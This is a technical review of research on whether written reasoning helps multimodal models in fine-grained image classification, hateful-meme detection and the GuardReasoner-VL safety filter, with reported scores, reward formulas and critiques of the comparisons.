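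Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) provide a better baseline in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* They also used Qwen2-VL-2B and four images per class, on aircraft, flowers, cars and pets, but asked the model for the label without giving it a list to choose from. Updating all the model's weights on labels alone gave an average accuracy of 55.6%. Training on the same labels with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, gave 80.2%. Visual-RFT's method, also with LoRA, reached 82.9%. Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA was slightly ahead on three of the four datasets, and its average was lower only because it scored 80.0% on cars, compared with 95.7% for Visual-RFT's method. When labelled images are this scarce, how a developer updates the weights can matter more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement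 learning.

Even with a better supervised baseline, reinforcement learning still has the advantage that the model samples new answers throughout training and learns from its current mistakes. Li and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed sets of better and worse answers prepared in advance. On aircraft, the variants of direct preference optimisation scored between 46% and 51%, while both kinds of reinforcement learning scored 74.4%.

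The high accuracies also depend on the shortened lists of classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but each question offered at most 100. Li and colleagues also tested models without any list on five datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet was then 54.8% with reasoning and 56.5% without, though part of the drop comes from marking synonyms as wrong. The averages across the five datasets were 73.0% with reasoning and 74.4% without. The whole difference came from Caltech101, and the two methods were practically equal on the other four. The case against reasoning is therefore weaker than the main table suggests, but these results don't suggest that reasoning helps.

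None of the models had more than seven billion parameters, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. On classification, the gap narrowed between the two-billion and seven-billion models. A model is also much less likely to guess correctly by chance from these longer lists of labels than from the two labels common in moderation.

### Evidence from prompting

These results fit earlier work on models not specially trained for the task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories, it raised the average only from 56.1 to 56.8, while using more computation.

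Sprague and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, up to 95% of the improvement from written reasoning came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. They found that the written steps helped mainly with carrying out a plan, such as doing the arithmetic, and that a program designed for such calculations did this better. Telling two flowers apart involves few steps of that kind.

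Chain of thought can also reduce accuracy on tasks where deliberation makes people do worse, a finding Li and colleagues cite from *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, a 2024 study by Ryan Liu and others. Zhu and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that reasoning can harm visual recognition. Like Sprague and colleagues' study, it examines reasoning only when a model is used, not during training.

### Longer reasoning and finer distinctions

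Fine-grained recognition, such as distinguishing car models or bird species, ought to be a good test for reasoning, because a person might compare the shape of a beak with several candidates before deciding. When Zhu and colleagues asked five open models to reason first, the models' average accuracy fell by two to six points. Pets were an exception, where reasoning raised accuracy in all five models, by as much as ten points. Pets were also the only dataset on which reasoning did better in Li and colleagues' main experiment.

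Zhu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to control the length of the reasoning. They gave an extra reward when the length fell within a set range, starting with 0 to 20 characters and ending with 60 to 80. Accuracy declined as the reasoning got longer. But 80 characters is only about a dozen words, so this result is weak evidence about the chains of hundreds or thousands of words that o1 and R1 are known for.

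Better-written reasoning did not solve the problem. Fine-tuning on explanations written by GPT-4o gave an average accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 80.2% for labels alone, and nearly all of the loss was on cars. Zhu and colleagues' best system, ReFine-RFT, reached 86.5% with a reasoning prompt and 85.2% with a direct one. This difference does not show that reasoning helps, because the system rewarded reasoning of no more than ten characters, barely enough for a word or two. It also gave partial credit for near misses, such as "Dodge Dakota" for "2007 Dodge Dakota Club Cab", which a right-or-wrong reward would treat like any other mistake.

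Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, did the opposite and rewarded longer responses. For a response of length L, the added reward was

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L-100)}},$$

which is close to 0 at a length of 90 and close to 1 at 110. On aircraft, the longer responses reduced accuracy. On a spatial test that requires reasoning about objects after recognising them, they improved it. More generally, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the accuracy of reasoning models often rises with the length of their reasoning and then falls.

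Chen and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict Li and colleagues' findings. Chen's group trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about aircraft, and it scored 83.3% with reasoning but only 63.6% when it had to answer directly. However, they did not use the same rewards to train a model to answer directly. A model that has always reasoned before answering may do badly when it has to answer directly, and Li and colleagues saw this when they tested their reasoning models on the datasets used for training. The drop shows how much the model relied on its usual format, but not that a classifier needs reasoning.

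The third dataset, which is closer to content moderation, contains photographs of banners and slogans that the model had to label positive or negative after training on 331 images. Supervised fine-tuning reached 90.7% with direct answers, and reinforcement learning reached 97.8% with reasoning. The reinforcement-trained model scored 97.2% when it answered without reasoning. Written reasoning therefore added little accuracy on this task once training had finished, although it may have helped during training.

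He, Geng and Peng (2026) make the best case for reasoning in *Fine-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four images per category from six datasets, holding back 40% of the categories to test it on unfamiliar ones. The tests were multiple-choice.

| Training | Familiar categories | Unfamiliar categories |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| Supervised | 81.4% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning | 71.5% | 71.1% |
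| Reinforcement learning, direct | 80.9% | 71.4% |
| Fine-R1 | 89.0% | 81.4% |

Plain reinforcement learning with reasoning made the model worse, and direct training did not help with unfamiliar categories. Fine-R1 also reasons before answering, but it differs from the plain recipe in two ways, and it beat direct training by ten points on unfamiliar categories.

The first is a cold start with 404 examples. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model about ten times as large, received each image with its correct label and wrote a structured explanation that described the image, named the likely candidates, compared them and chose one. He and colleagues checked the results by hand.

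The second is a form of reinforcement learning that uses images in threes: the original, another from the same category, and one from the most similar-looking different category. The algorithm pools responses to the first two images, which teaches the model to cope with variation within a category. For the third, it looks at the ratio

$$g = \frac{p(z, y \mid x)}{p(z, y \mid x')},$$

where z and y are again the reasoning and the label, x is the original image or its match, and x′ is the lookalike. If g is close to 1, the model would have written much the same thing about the wrong bird. An extra term in the objective rewards the model for making the two probabilities differ, which is a direct way of tying the reasoning to the picture.

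The ten-point lead therefore reflects the combined effect of written reasoning, explanations from a larger model, and extra comparisons between images. In a separate test without multiple-choice options, the cold start accounted for 13.3 of the 16.4 points that Fine-R1 gained over the untrained model. Ordinary reinforcement learning added 1.6 points and the image comparisons added the remaining 1.5. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require training a direct-answer model with the same image comparisons and equivalent help from the larger model. Still, the result shows that a good cold start can make reasoning useful in a task where plain reinforcement learning did not.

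He and colleagues also found that a simple classifier using the model's internal image features identified birds with 84.3% accuracy before training and 85.0% after. The features had hardly improved, which suggests that the model had become better at using the visual information and knowledge it already had. A model that lacks the knowledge needs another source. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study, used direct training as its default for recognising plants and animals. On four-option questions about plant species, direct training raised a two-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 30.2% to 32.0%. Training the model's internal features to match those of a specialist biology model brought accuracy to 32.7%. It also raised the rate of getting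 every level of the classification right from 6.5% in the untrained model to 12.8%.

### Learning when to skip reasoning

Adaptive-Thinking converged on one style per task. In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to make the choice depend on the question. They found that prompting alone did not work, because the model kept writing out its reasoning even for easy questions. Their method, TON, first shows the model that it can skip reasoning. The model writes explanations for questions and their given answers, and the researchers blank out a random half of the explanations before fine-tuning the model on them. They then train it with GRPO, rewarding correct answers with or without reasoning.

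On a test of counting objects, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 93.5% with ordinary GRPO and 98.5% with TON, while its average response shrank from 227 tokens to 28. On geometry problems, the 7B model scored 44% with GRPO and 61% with TON, and its average response shrank from 1,069 tokens to 112. It is surprising that skipping reasoning would help so much with geometry. TON included a round of supervised fine-tuning that the ordinary GRPO models in these two tests did not have, which may explain the gain, so the reductions in length are more convincing than the improvements in accuracy.

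Wang and colleagues also compared answers with and without reasoning on a phone-navigation task after supervised fine-tuning. About 52% of the answers were correct both ways, and another 14.5% were correct only without reasoning. A classifier that could identify both groups and skip reasoning on them would use less compute and be more accurate. Wang and colleagues did not test image classification, however, and a short answer does not prove that the model has judged the question correctly. A classifier might be confident about a meme whose second meaning it has missed, and so skip the reasoning.

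### Direct training can bring reasoning back

A language model trained without its reasoning mode can still learn to reason in its answers, which blurs the distinction between training with and without reasoning. Some models, such as Qwen3, have a reasoning mode and a direct mode. In direct mode, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to its response. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (October 2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics in direct mode only, with no reward for reasoning. The eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words and phrases associated with checking, such as "wait", became ten times as common.

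Zhu and colleagues measured the same shift inside the model. Let v be the difference between the original model's average activations in its two modes on the same text, and δ the change that training produced in direct mode. The quantity

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \delta, v \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

is 0 if training has not moved the model towards its reasoning mode and 1 if it has moved it the full distance in that direction. It reached 0.56 for the eight-billion-parameter model and 0.21 for the smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

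To test whether this shift caused the improvement, they identified eight dimensions of the activations that distinguish the two modes. While the trained model was writing, they replaced its values in those dimensions with the original model's. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy, while doing the same with eight random dimensions removed none of it. Much of the apparent improvement in direct answering therefore came from the model again using reasoning ability it already had. This probably happened because correct responses to a question tended to resemble the reasoning mode more than incorrect ones did, so rewarding them moved the model toward that mode.

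Image classifiers have less scope for this. Li and colleagues' exact-match reward is zero for any response that contains more than the label, and Qwen2-VL has no separate reasoning mode to return to. But a developer who trains a hybrid model as a direct classifier, and accepts the right label anywhere in its response, could end up with a classifier that still reasons and costs more per item. Requiring the output to match the label exactly would keep responses short, but might not stop the model's internal activations from shifting.

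## Hateful memes: why plain reinforcement learning fell short

*ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that plain reinforcement learning brought no benefit on hateful memes, although they seem better suited to written reasoning than car models or flowers. On Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached an F1 score of 75.0 after supervised fine-tuning to give the label directly, and 74.5 after GRPO with reasoning before the label. The paper's revised recipe, also called ExPO-HM, reached 81.1.

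### The datasets

Mei and colleagues used three datasets. Each has a yes/no label for hatefulness as well as more detailed labels.

| Dataset | Subject | Training memes | Test memes | Detailed labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hateful Memes | Attacks on protected groups | 8,500 | 1,000 | Group attacked (five kinds), type of attack (seven kinds) |
| MAMI | Misogyny | 9,000 | 1,000 | Objectification, shaming, stereotype, violence |
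| PrideMM | LGBTQ+ themes | 5,063 | 507 | Type of target, stance towards LGBTQ+ people |

MAMI's memes come from social media, meme sites and anti-women forums. Hateful Memes is the only one of the three datasets with human-written explanations, which cover about 3,200 of its hateful memes.

### The cost of explaining first

These are the macro F1 scores on the yes/no task:

| Training of the 7B model | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
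|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised, direct | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| RA-HMD, direct | 80.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |
| Supervised, reasoning first | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| ExPO-HM, reasoning first | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

The half-point gap on Hateful Memes could be due to chance, which can shift a score on 1,000 memes by more than a point. But plain GRPO also trailed direct fine-tuning on the other two datasets, and with the three-billion-parameter model it trailed by 8.5 points on Hateful Memes (63.4 against 71.9).

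Reinforcement learning does not seem to have caused the drop in performance. Among the models that reasoned first, GRPO did as well as supervised fine-tuning on Hateful Memes and four to five points better on the other datasets. It started from a lower level because reasoning first had made the supervised model worse. Mei and colleagues did not use GRPO to train a model to answer directly, although that was the better method in most of the image-classification experiments. Their results therefore can't show how well reinforcement learning on the labels alone would have done.

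RA-HMD, an earlier system by Mei and others, classifies memes directly. It fine-tunes the same base model in two stages, then trains a classifier and a retriever on the model's internal vectors so that similar memes can inform the decision. ExPO-HM outperforms it on all three datasets, but only by about one point on each.

### What the explanations missed

One meme in the Hateful Memes dataset shows a woman with the caption "and just like that this sandwich maker doubles as an ironing board". The model trained with plain GRPO explained it as a joke about a kitchen appliance and labeled it harmless. It read the caption correctly but missed that the "sandwich maker" was the woman. Mei and colleagues found that explanations often failed this way, missing the group under attack or the type of attack.

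Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, found a similar weakness in six open models that had no task-specific training. They built a test from pictures and captions that are harmless separately, and used another language model to grade the models' explanations. At least 87.5% of the explanations described the picture and the text adequately, but only 52% to 76%, depending on the model, adequately explained why the combination was harmful. One example showed a machine producing hundred-dollar bills above the words "look like a million bucks". The model described both correctly but missed the reference to counterfeiting.

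Mei and colleagues also blame the yes/no reward, which is the same whether or not the explanation names the right group. Under plain GRPO, responses on the yes/no task averaged 28 tokens, about a sentence.

### A policy manual, then detailed labels

Their remedy imitates the training of human moderators, who study written rules and practise on specific violations instead of learning from yes/no labels alone.

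ExPO-HM starts with supervised fine-tuning on a policy manual. A human expert turned each dataset's annotation guidelines into a short list of definitions, such as "Mocking: Belittling or making jokes about a group". The model receives the meme with this list and learns to name the type of attack or the group attacked. When Mei and colleagues used human-written explanations for this stage instead, the final score was lower (79.2 rather than 81.1), which they attribute to the difference between those texts and what the model would write itself.

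The model is then trained with GRPO, reasoning before each answer. In the first half of training, every question asks for detailed labels, and the accuracy reward gives partial credit for a partly correct list and deducts for naming too many categories. In the second half, half the questions ask only whether the meme is hateful. Other schedules worked about as well, as long as the detailed questions came first. With this order, the average response on the yes/no task grew from 28 tokens to 52.

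### Rewarding a decisive explanation

The remaining change concerns the explanation itself. Human-written explanations are scarce and people disagree about what makes a good one, so Mei and colleagues measure how firmly an explanation settles the decision. For a meme and prompt x, an explanation e and a decision d, the conditional decision entropy is

$$H(d \mid e, x) = -\sum_{d} p(d \mid e, x)\, \log_2 p(d \mid e, x).$$

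If the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability after writing its explanation, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives one of them a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on whether the decision is correct, so an explanation that makes the model confident in the wrong label also has low entropy.

The reward takes correctness into account. At the default settings, an entropy of 0.1 bits or less counts as confident and 0.5 bits or more as uncertain. A model that is 89% sure already counts as uncertain. The table gives the reward for four decisions and the total after adding 1 for a correct label and 1 for the correct format.

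| Decision | Probability of the chosen label | Entropy | Entropy reward | Total reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right and confident | 0.99 | 0.08 | +0.20 | 2.20 |
| Right but uncertain | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.99 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Wrong but uncertain | 0.60 | 0.97 | +0.20 | 1.20 |

The reward changes linearly between the two thresholds. At a probability of 0.95, for example, a right answer earns 0.11 and a wrong one earns 0.09.

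A correct label still earns far more reward than well-placed doubt. But the extra term can matter a good deal in GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. If every answer to a meme is wrong, those whose explanations left more doubt now score higher, and training can move the model away from its confident mistake.

### What each change added

Mei and colleagues tested the changes on Hateful Memes by adding them one at a time. The scores for detailed labels are micro F1, which pools all categories, so common ones count for more.

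| Training | Hateful or not | Type of attack | Group attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 |
| With the policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
| With detailed labels first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 |
| With the entropy reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

The manual improved the detailed labels much more than the yes/no decision, which gained only 1.3 points. Putting the detailed questions first added 2.6 points to the yes/no score, and the entropy reward added another 2.7. These figures depend partly on the order in which the researchers added the changes, because they did not test the entropy reward without the other changes.

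ExPO-HM also improved on every type of attack, including mocking (from 18.4 to 60.0) and claims of inferiority (from 12.0 to 46.0). The scores for rarer types are less reliable, since the rise for slurs from 22.2 to 66.7 is based on four examples.

### Fewer mistakes or better-placed doubt?

ExPO-HM was better calibrated than plain GRPO. Expected calibration error fell from 22.1% to 16.0% in the seven-billion-parameter model and from 39.4% to 23.2% in the smaller one. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.287 to 0.214 in the larger model and from 0.441 to 0.283 in the smaller. The larger drop highlighted in the paper, from 0.590 to 0.283, compares ExPO-HM with the smaller model before any training.

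Much of this improvement may come from making fewer mistakes. A model that is always completely certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate, and ExPO-HM is close to completely certain. Its average entropy on the validation set was 0.019 when it was right and 0.048 when it was wrong, and even 0.048 corresponds to more than 99% confidence. Plain GRPO had much higher entropy, but its entropy was slightly lower when it was wrong (0.226) than when it was right (0.278). ExPO-HM is correctly less certain when it is wrong, but its entropy is still so low that a moderator has little uncertainty to act on.

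The reward encourages overconfidence, as Visual-RFT's confidence term did. Suppose that, after a given explanation, there is a 70% chance that the recorded label is "hateful". A model that gives "hateful" a probability of 0.99 receives an average of 0.82 from the accuracy and entropy rewards, while one that gives it the well-calibrated probability of 0.7 receives 0.66. A team would still have to recalibrate the model's scores before setting thresholds on them.

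### How useful were the explanations?

Three annotators rated each explanation from 0 to 4, with a human-written explanation for reference. The average rose from 1.6 with plain GRPO to 2.2 with ExPO-HM. A 2 means that an explanation is partially helpful but would need major edits before a moderator could use it. GPT-4o mini also scored the explanations from 0 to 10 by comparing them with the human-written ones, and its average score rose from 5.2 to 6.2. The human-written explanations cover only hateful memes, so GPT-4o mini's scores don't measure how well a model explains why a meme is acceptable.

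The annotators also judged whether the decision followed from the explanation. It did in all cases with ExPO-HM and in 96% of cases with plain GRPO, including cases where both the explanation and the decision were wrong. In the visual puzzles, by contrast, reasoning and answer often disagreed.

A correct label can still come with a strange explanation. One meme with the recorded label "hateful" shows dogs with the caption "a group of men". ExPO-HM predicted that label, and its explanation described the comparison as degrading to men but also included an objection to "speciesism", or prejudice against animals.

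### Rewarding similarity to a reference explanation

Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?*, rewarded the explanation more directly. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which already had a reasoning mode, to write private reasoning, then a label, then an explanation for the user. The reward was

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{label}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{length}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{similarity}}.$$

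The length term is highest for an explanation of 100 words, and the similarity term uses METEOR, a measure of word overlap with a reference explanation. Each term can change the reward by at most 0.05, an eighth of the reward for a correct label. But when all the answers in a group have the same label and format, only these terms make their rewards differ, and GRPO magnifies those differences by dividing by the standard deviation.

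The system reached 81.2% accuracy on Hateful Memes, compared with 79.9% for the group's earlier supervised system, while macro F1 stayed at 0.79. The similarity score rose from 0.49 to 0.52. The test set had 2,000 memes, 750 of them hateful, so these results are not directly comparable with ExPO-HM's.

The experiments separate the warm-up from the reinforcement learning. These are the accuracies:

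| Supervised warm-up | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 70.2% | 76.8% |
| Labels and explanations | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| With detailed labels added | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| With reasoning by GPT-4.1 added | 79.2% | 81.2% |

GRPO added two to three points after each kind of warm-up. Training on GPT-4.1's reasoning during warm-up helped before GRPO but made almost no difference afterwards. The responses of the model trained on this reasoning also became much shorter during GRPO, because most of the text wasn't needed to earn the reward.

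A follow-up paper, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), added a penalty for reasoning below a minimum length. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.0%, a difference of 16 memes in a single training run. A direct classifier built on the instruction-tuned version of the same model reached 78.0%. But on Arabic memes with four labels for propaganda, the direct classifier was more accurate (76.6% against 72.6%), and the two models had almost the same macro F1.

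It is unclear whether Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking benefits from reasoning about memes before this training. Kmainasi and colleagues found that a chain-of-thought prompt raised its macro F1 on Hateful Memes from 65.2 to 69.4, while Saha and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 52.9 to 42.0. Their ordinary prompt also asked for a rationale, so the two comparisons differ in their prompts as well as their test data. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of six of the seven models Saha and colleagues tested on this dataset, including GPT-5.5, which fell from 71.7 to 67.1.

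Another proposal is to reward parts of the reasoning: identifying the evidence in the picture and text, connecting the two, and reaching a label that follows. Compared with training on labels alone, this improved results on 81% of tests using datasets the model had not trained on, with an average gain of 2.5 points of macro F1. Such tests matter because high scores on familiar data can be misleading. One label-trained classifier scored 80.8 on the COVID-19 memes it was trained to classify but 47.3 on Hateful Memes.

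### SGoT-R1: reasoning without reinforcement learning

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained *SGoT-R1* by supervised distillation rather than R1's reinforcement learning, despite its name. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the profiles of real Twitter users from ten occupational groups and asked it to interpret each meme as those users might. Each simulated user described the picture and text, related them to each other, identified the attitude towards any group involved, and looked for a hidden meaning. Software then grouped similar interpretations at each step and linked the groups into a graph, and a language model summarised each group. Qwen2-VL-7B learned to write this graph before giving the label.

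On the same 1,000 test memes that Mei and colleagues used, SGoT-R1 reached 84.5% accuracy and a macro F1 of 84.3, higher than ExPO-HM. The paper reports a gain of 8.9 points over the best earlier method in its comparison, which scored 75.6%, but the comparison leaves out RA-HMD. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same base model on labels reached 78.6%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is 5.9 points.

Writing an interpretation first can therefore help a lot when a stronger model supplies the examples. The gain could come from reasoning at inference or from knowledge Qwen absorbed from Gemini during training. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the graphs could do as well without writing one. When they gave the graphs to GPT-4o as extra input, its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.1%, so the graphs helped but were far from sufficient without training on the labels.

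### How much came from richer labels?

ExPO-HM and the plain GRPO model both trained on detailed labels, which a yes/no classifier normally doesn't get. The plain GRPO model learned from these labels during its warm-up, and from a random mixture of detailed and yes/no questions during reinforcement learning. ExPO-HM's 6.6-point lead over it therefore came from the definitions, the order of the questions and the entropy reward.

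Another comparison shows that the detailed labels did matter in the warm-up. Mei and colleagues varied the warm-up and then applied the same reinforcement learning each time, starting with detailed questions and using the entropy reward. The final score was 73.3 without a warm-up and 73.5 after a warm-up on yes/no labels. It rose to 78.9 with detailed labels and to 81.1 when the manual's definitions accompanied them.

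In the experiments by Kmainasi and colleagues, detailed labels added only 0.7 points after GRPO, probably because even the simplest warm-up included explanations of about 100 words. Those explanations would often name the group and the attack, so the labels would mostly repeat information the model already had.

Some memes also require knowledge that neither kind of label provides. Both plain GRPO and ExPO-HM missed the hostility in a meme that linked the September 11 attacks to immigration. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) supplied such knowledge before training the model to classify. Their system, ProKDA, looks up relevant concepts on Wikipedia and writes an account of each training meme from the results, the recorded label and the target of the attack. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first learns to produce these accounts, then learns to answer yes or no directly. A final round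 of direct preference optimisation uses only the memes the model is still unsure about and trains it to prefer the correct label to the opposite one.

| Training of the 7B model | Macro F1 on Hateful Memes |
|---|---:|
| Explanation, then label | 70.9 |
| Direct label | 75.2 |
| Direct label, then unsure cases | 80.3 |
| Background knowledge, then direct label | 81.8 |
| Background knowledge, direct label, then unsure cases | 83.4 |

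The model in the third row scored 80.3, within a point of ExPO-HM, using only yes/no labels and no written reasoning. Better use of the same labels therefore improved on ordinary fine-tuning by more than five points. Background knowledge added another three. The first two rows also show that explanations can hurt performance when the model has to write them before its label, even though the same material helps when the model learns from it beforehand.

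ProKDA can still explain a meme when asked, but it writes the explanation separately from the label. Human raters scored the soundness of its explanations at 3.67 out of 5, compared with 2.14 for the untrained model's.

### When the label is disputed

Facebook's annotators agreed only moderately about their memes, but a verifiable reward takes every recorded label as correct.

Wang and colleagues use a meme of dogs captioned "a group of men" to illustrate how readers can differ: one might think it compares men to cute puppies, another that it insults them. The model trained with plain GRPO classified it as a harmless visual pun. Because the recorded label is "hateful", an accuracy reward scores that reading as wrong, however careful the model's reasoning is.

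Across many such memes, the reward also trains the model to hide disagreement. If 60% of the recorded labels for a certain kind of meme are "hateful" and nothing in the memes distinguishes these from the rest, the model gets the highest reward by always answering "hateful". ExPO-HM's entropy reward does not change this. SGoT-R1's simulated users preserve some disagreement in the written graph, but its training target is still a single recorded label.

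Unreliable labels can do more harm than is apparent from overall accuracy. In their follow-up, Kmainasi and colleagues continued training their best model on 2,000 unlabelled memes from other English datasets. They chose memes on which the model's answers varied, and rewarded each answer that matched the majority of the model's 16 attempts. Accuracy on Hateful Memes barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.8%, but recall on hateful memes fell from 72.9% to 64.4%. The model missed about 64 more hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 59 fewer harmless ones. The majority answers had leaned towards "not hateful", and the reward strengthened that tendency. The labels came from the model and the new memes differed from the test data, so the result is only indirect evidence about disagreement among people. The same method slightly improved macro F1 on the Arabic memes, where the unlabelled examples came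 from the same sources as the test set.

Defining the violation more precisely in a policy manual can settle some disputes, but it also ties the classifier to one set of rules, and Mei and colleagues warn that a different community may need different ones. Where annotators still disagree, a developer could keep the share who called a meme hateful and reward the model for giving a probability close to that share. This would require datasets that include individual votes instead of a single label, and none of these experiments trained a model this way.

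## GuardReasoner-VL: a safety filter for text and images that reasons first

A guard model has to catch hateful memes, requests for help with a crime, harmful replies from the AI system it protects, and photographs that would be unacceptable even without a caption. In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model for all of these. It accepts text, an image or both, writes out its reasoning, and then gives the user's request and the AI's reply separate labels of "harmful" or "unharmful". The three- and seven-billion-parameter versions both start from Qwen2.5-VL.

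The same group's earlier GuardReasoner handled only text. According to *ReasoningShield* (2025), GuardReasoner was trained with supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, then direct preference optimisation on difficult examples. GuardReasoner-VL keeps the fine-tuning but uses GRPO for the second stage.

### Reasoning written to fit the label

The training set has 123,096 examples: 63,799 text-only, 46,030 text-image pairs, and 13,267 image-only. The image-only examples come from five collections, including Hateful Memes, political memes and deceptive advertisements. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each example, in about five short steps.

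Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the recorded labels in the prompt and told it to reason towards them without mentioning that it had them. GPT-4o therefore had to justify any labels that were wrong. For the cold start, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on this reasoning and the labels, in three passes through the data.

### Selecting and joining hard examples

They then had the fine-tuned model label the whole training set four times, with high randomness, and kept only the examples it got wrong every time. GRPO can still learn from some of these examples, although it normally learns nothing when every answer in a group is wrong. An example that the model gets right in 10% of its attempts has a 66% chance of passing this filter, and then an 81% chance of at least one correct answer among the 16 that GRPO samples. Wrong labels are a bigger worry. If a meme's recorded label is wrong, a model that judges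 the meme sensibly will be marked wrong all four times, so the filter probably raises the share of wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues made the set harder still by joining random pairs of these examples, combining their texts and merging their images. A joined example counts as harmful if either part was harmful, which teaches the model to find a dangerous request hidden among harmless material. Joined examples make up 20% of the 12,000 used for reinforcement learning.

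The labelling rule assumes that two harmless inputs stay harmless when combined, but the Hateful Memes dataset contains many exceptions. Random pairs will rarely produce such exceptions, but the model cannot learn to recognise them from the joined examples.

### A reward that depends on length

For the reinforcement learning itself, Liu and colleagues left out GRPO's penalty for drifting away from a reference model, so that the model could change more freely. They also tightened the clipping limit during training. At step s of a run with S steps, the limit is

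$$B_s = 0.2 \prod_{i=1}^{s}\left(1-\frac{i}{S}\right).$$

In a run of 100 steps, it would fall from 0.2 to 0.11 by step 10 and to 0.02 by step 20, so free exploration would be short.

The reward starts with a score for correctness. If a is 1 when the label for the request is right, b is 1 when the label for the reply is right, and F is 1 when the format is right (each is otherwise 0), then

$$r_{\text{safety}} = F\,(0.5a + 0.5b), \qquad r = \frac{r_{\text{safety}} - 1}{\min(\ell, \beta)^2},$$

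where ℓ is the length of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a cut-off beyond which extra length has no effect. The main model uses a β of 1. Suppose an output labels the request correctly and the reply wrongly, so that r_safety is 0.5. If its reasoning has a length of 0.25, the reward is −0.5 / 0.25², or −8. At a length of 0.5, it is −0.5 / 0.5², or −2. The longer output has made the same mistake and loses only a quarter as much.

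| Output | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both labels right | 0 | 0 |
| One label right | −8 | −2 |
| Both labels wrong | −16 | −4 |

This reward never favors brevity, although Liu and colleagues present it as a balance between performance and token use. A correct output gets 0 at any length, while a wrong one scores higher if it is longer. A long output with both labels wrong (−4) even scores higher than a short one with a single mistake (−8). If all 16 answers to a question are equally wrong, GRPO would normally learn nothing from them, but here their different lengths give them different rewards, which train the model to write more.

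The cut-off limits this. In a more economical version called Eco, β is 1/6, and an output with one wrong label scores −18 at any length above 1/6. The seven-billion-parameter Eco model wrote 180 tokens on average instead of 208, and its average F1 was 77.2% instead of 78.3%.

### What reinforcement learning added

The seven-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 79.07% on harmful prompts, averaged across eight benchmarks weighted by size. On images alone, it scored 70.84% and the three-billion-parameter model scored 70.93%, so the larger model had no advantage there.

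Liu and colleagues tested the reinforcement-learning stage by removing the joined examples, the shrinking clip limit and the length term one at a time. Each removal lowered F1, but they show the results only in charts. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor system, gives figures for the stage as a whole. After fine-tuning on written reasoning, its seven-billion-parameter model scored 85.35% on prompts and 71.81% on replies. GRPO raised these to 86.39% and 72.85%. Reinforcement learning, the most complicated part of the recipe, therefore added only about one point to each score.

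### The 19-point lead

*GuardReasoner-VL* claims in its abstract a lead of 19.27% over the runner-up, and Liu and colleagues kept that figure in the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The lead is in percentage points, averaged over prompts and replies. The runner-up is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they started from, used with a prompt and no safety training. The figure therefore measures what their whole training process added, not how reasoning compares with direct classification.

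The specialised guard models come lower in the ranking mainly because many of them cannot read images. These are the F1 scores on prompts:

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | GuardReasoner 8B, text only | GuardReasoner-VL 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text (six benchmarks) | 58.04% | 81.09% | 79.88% |
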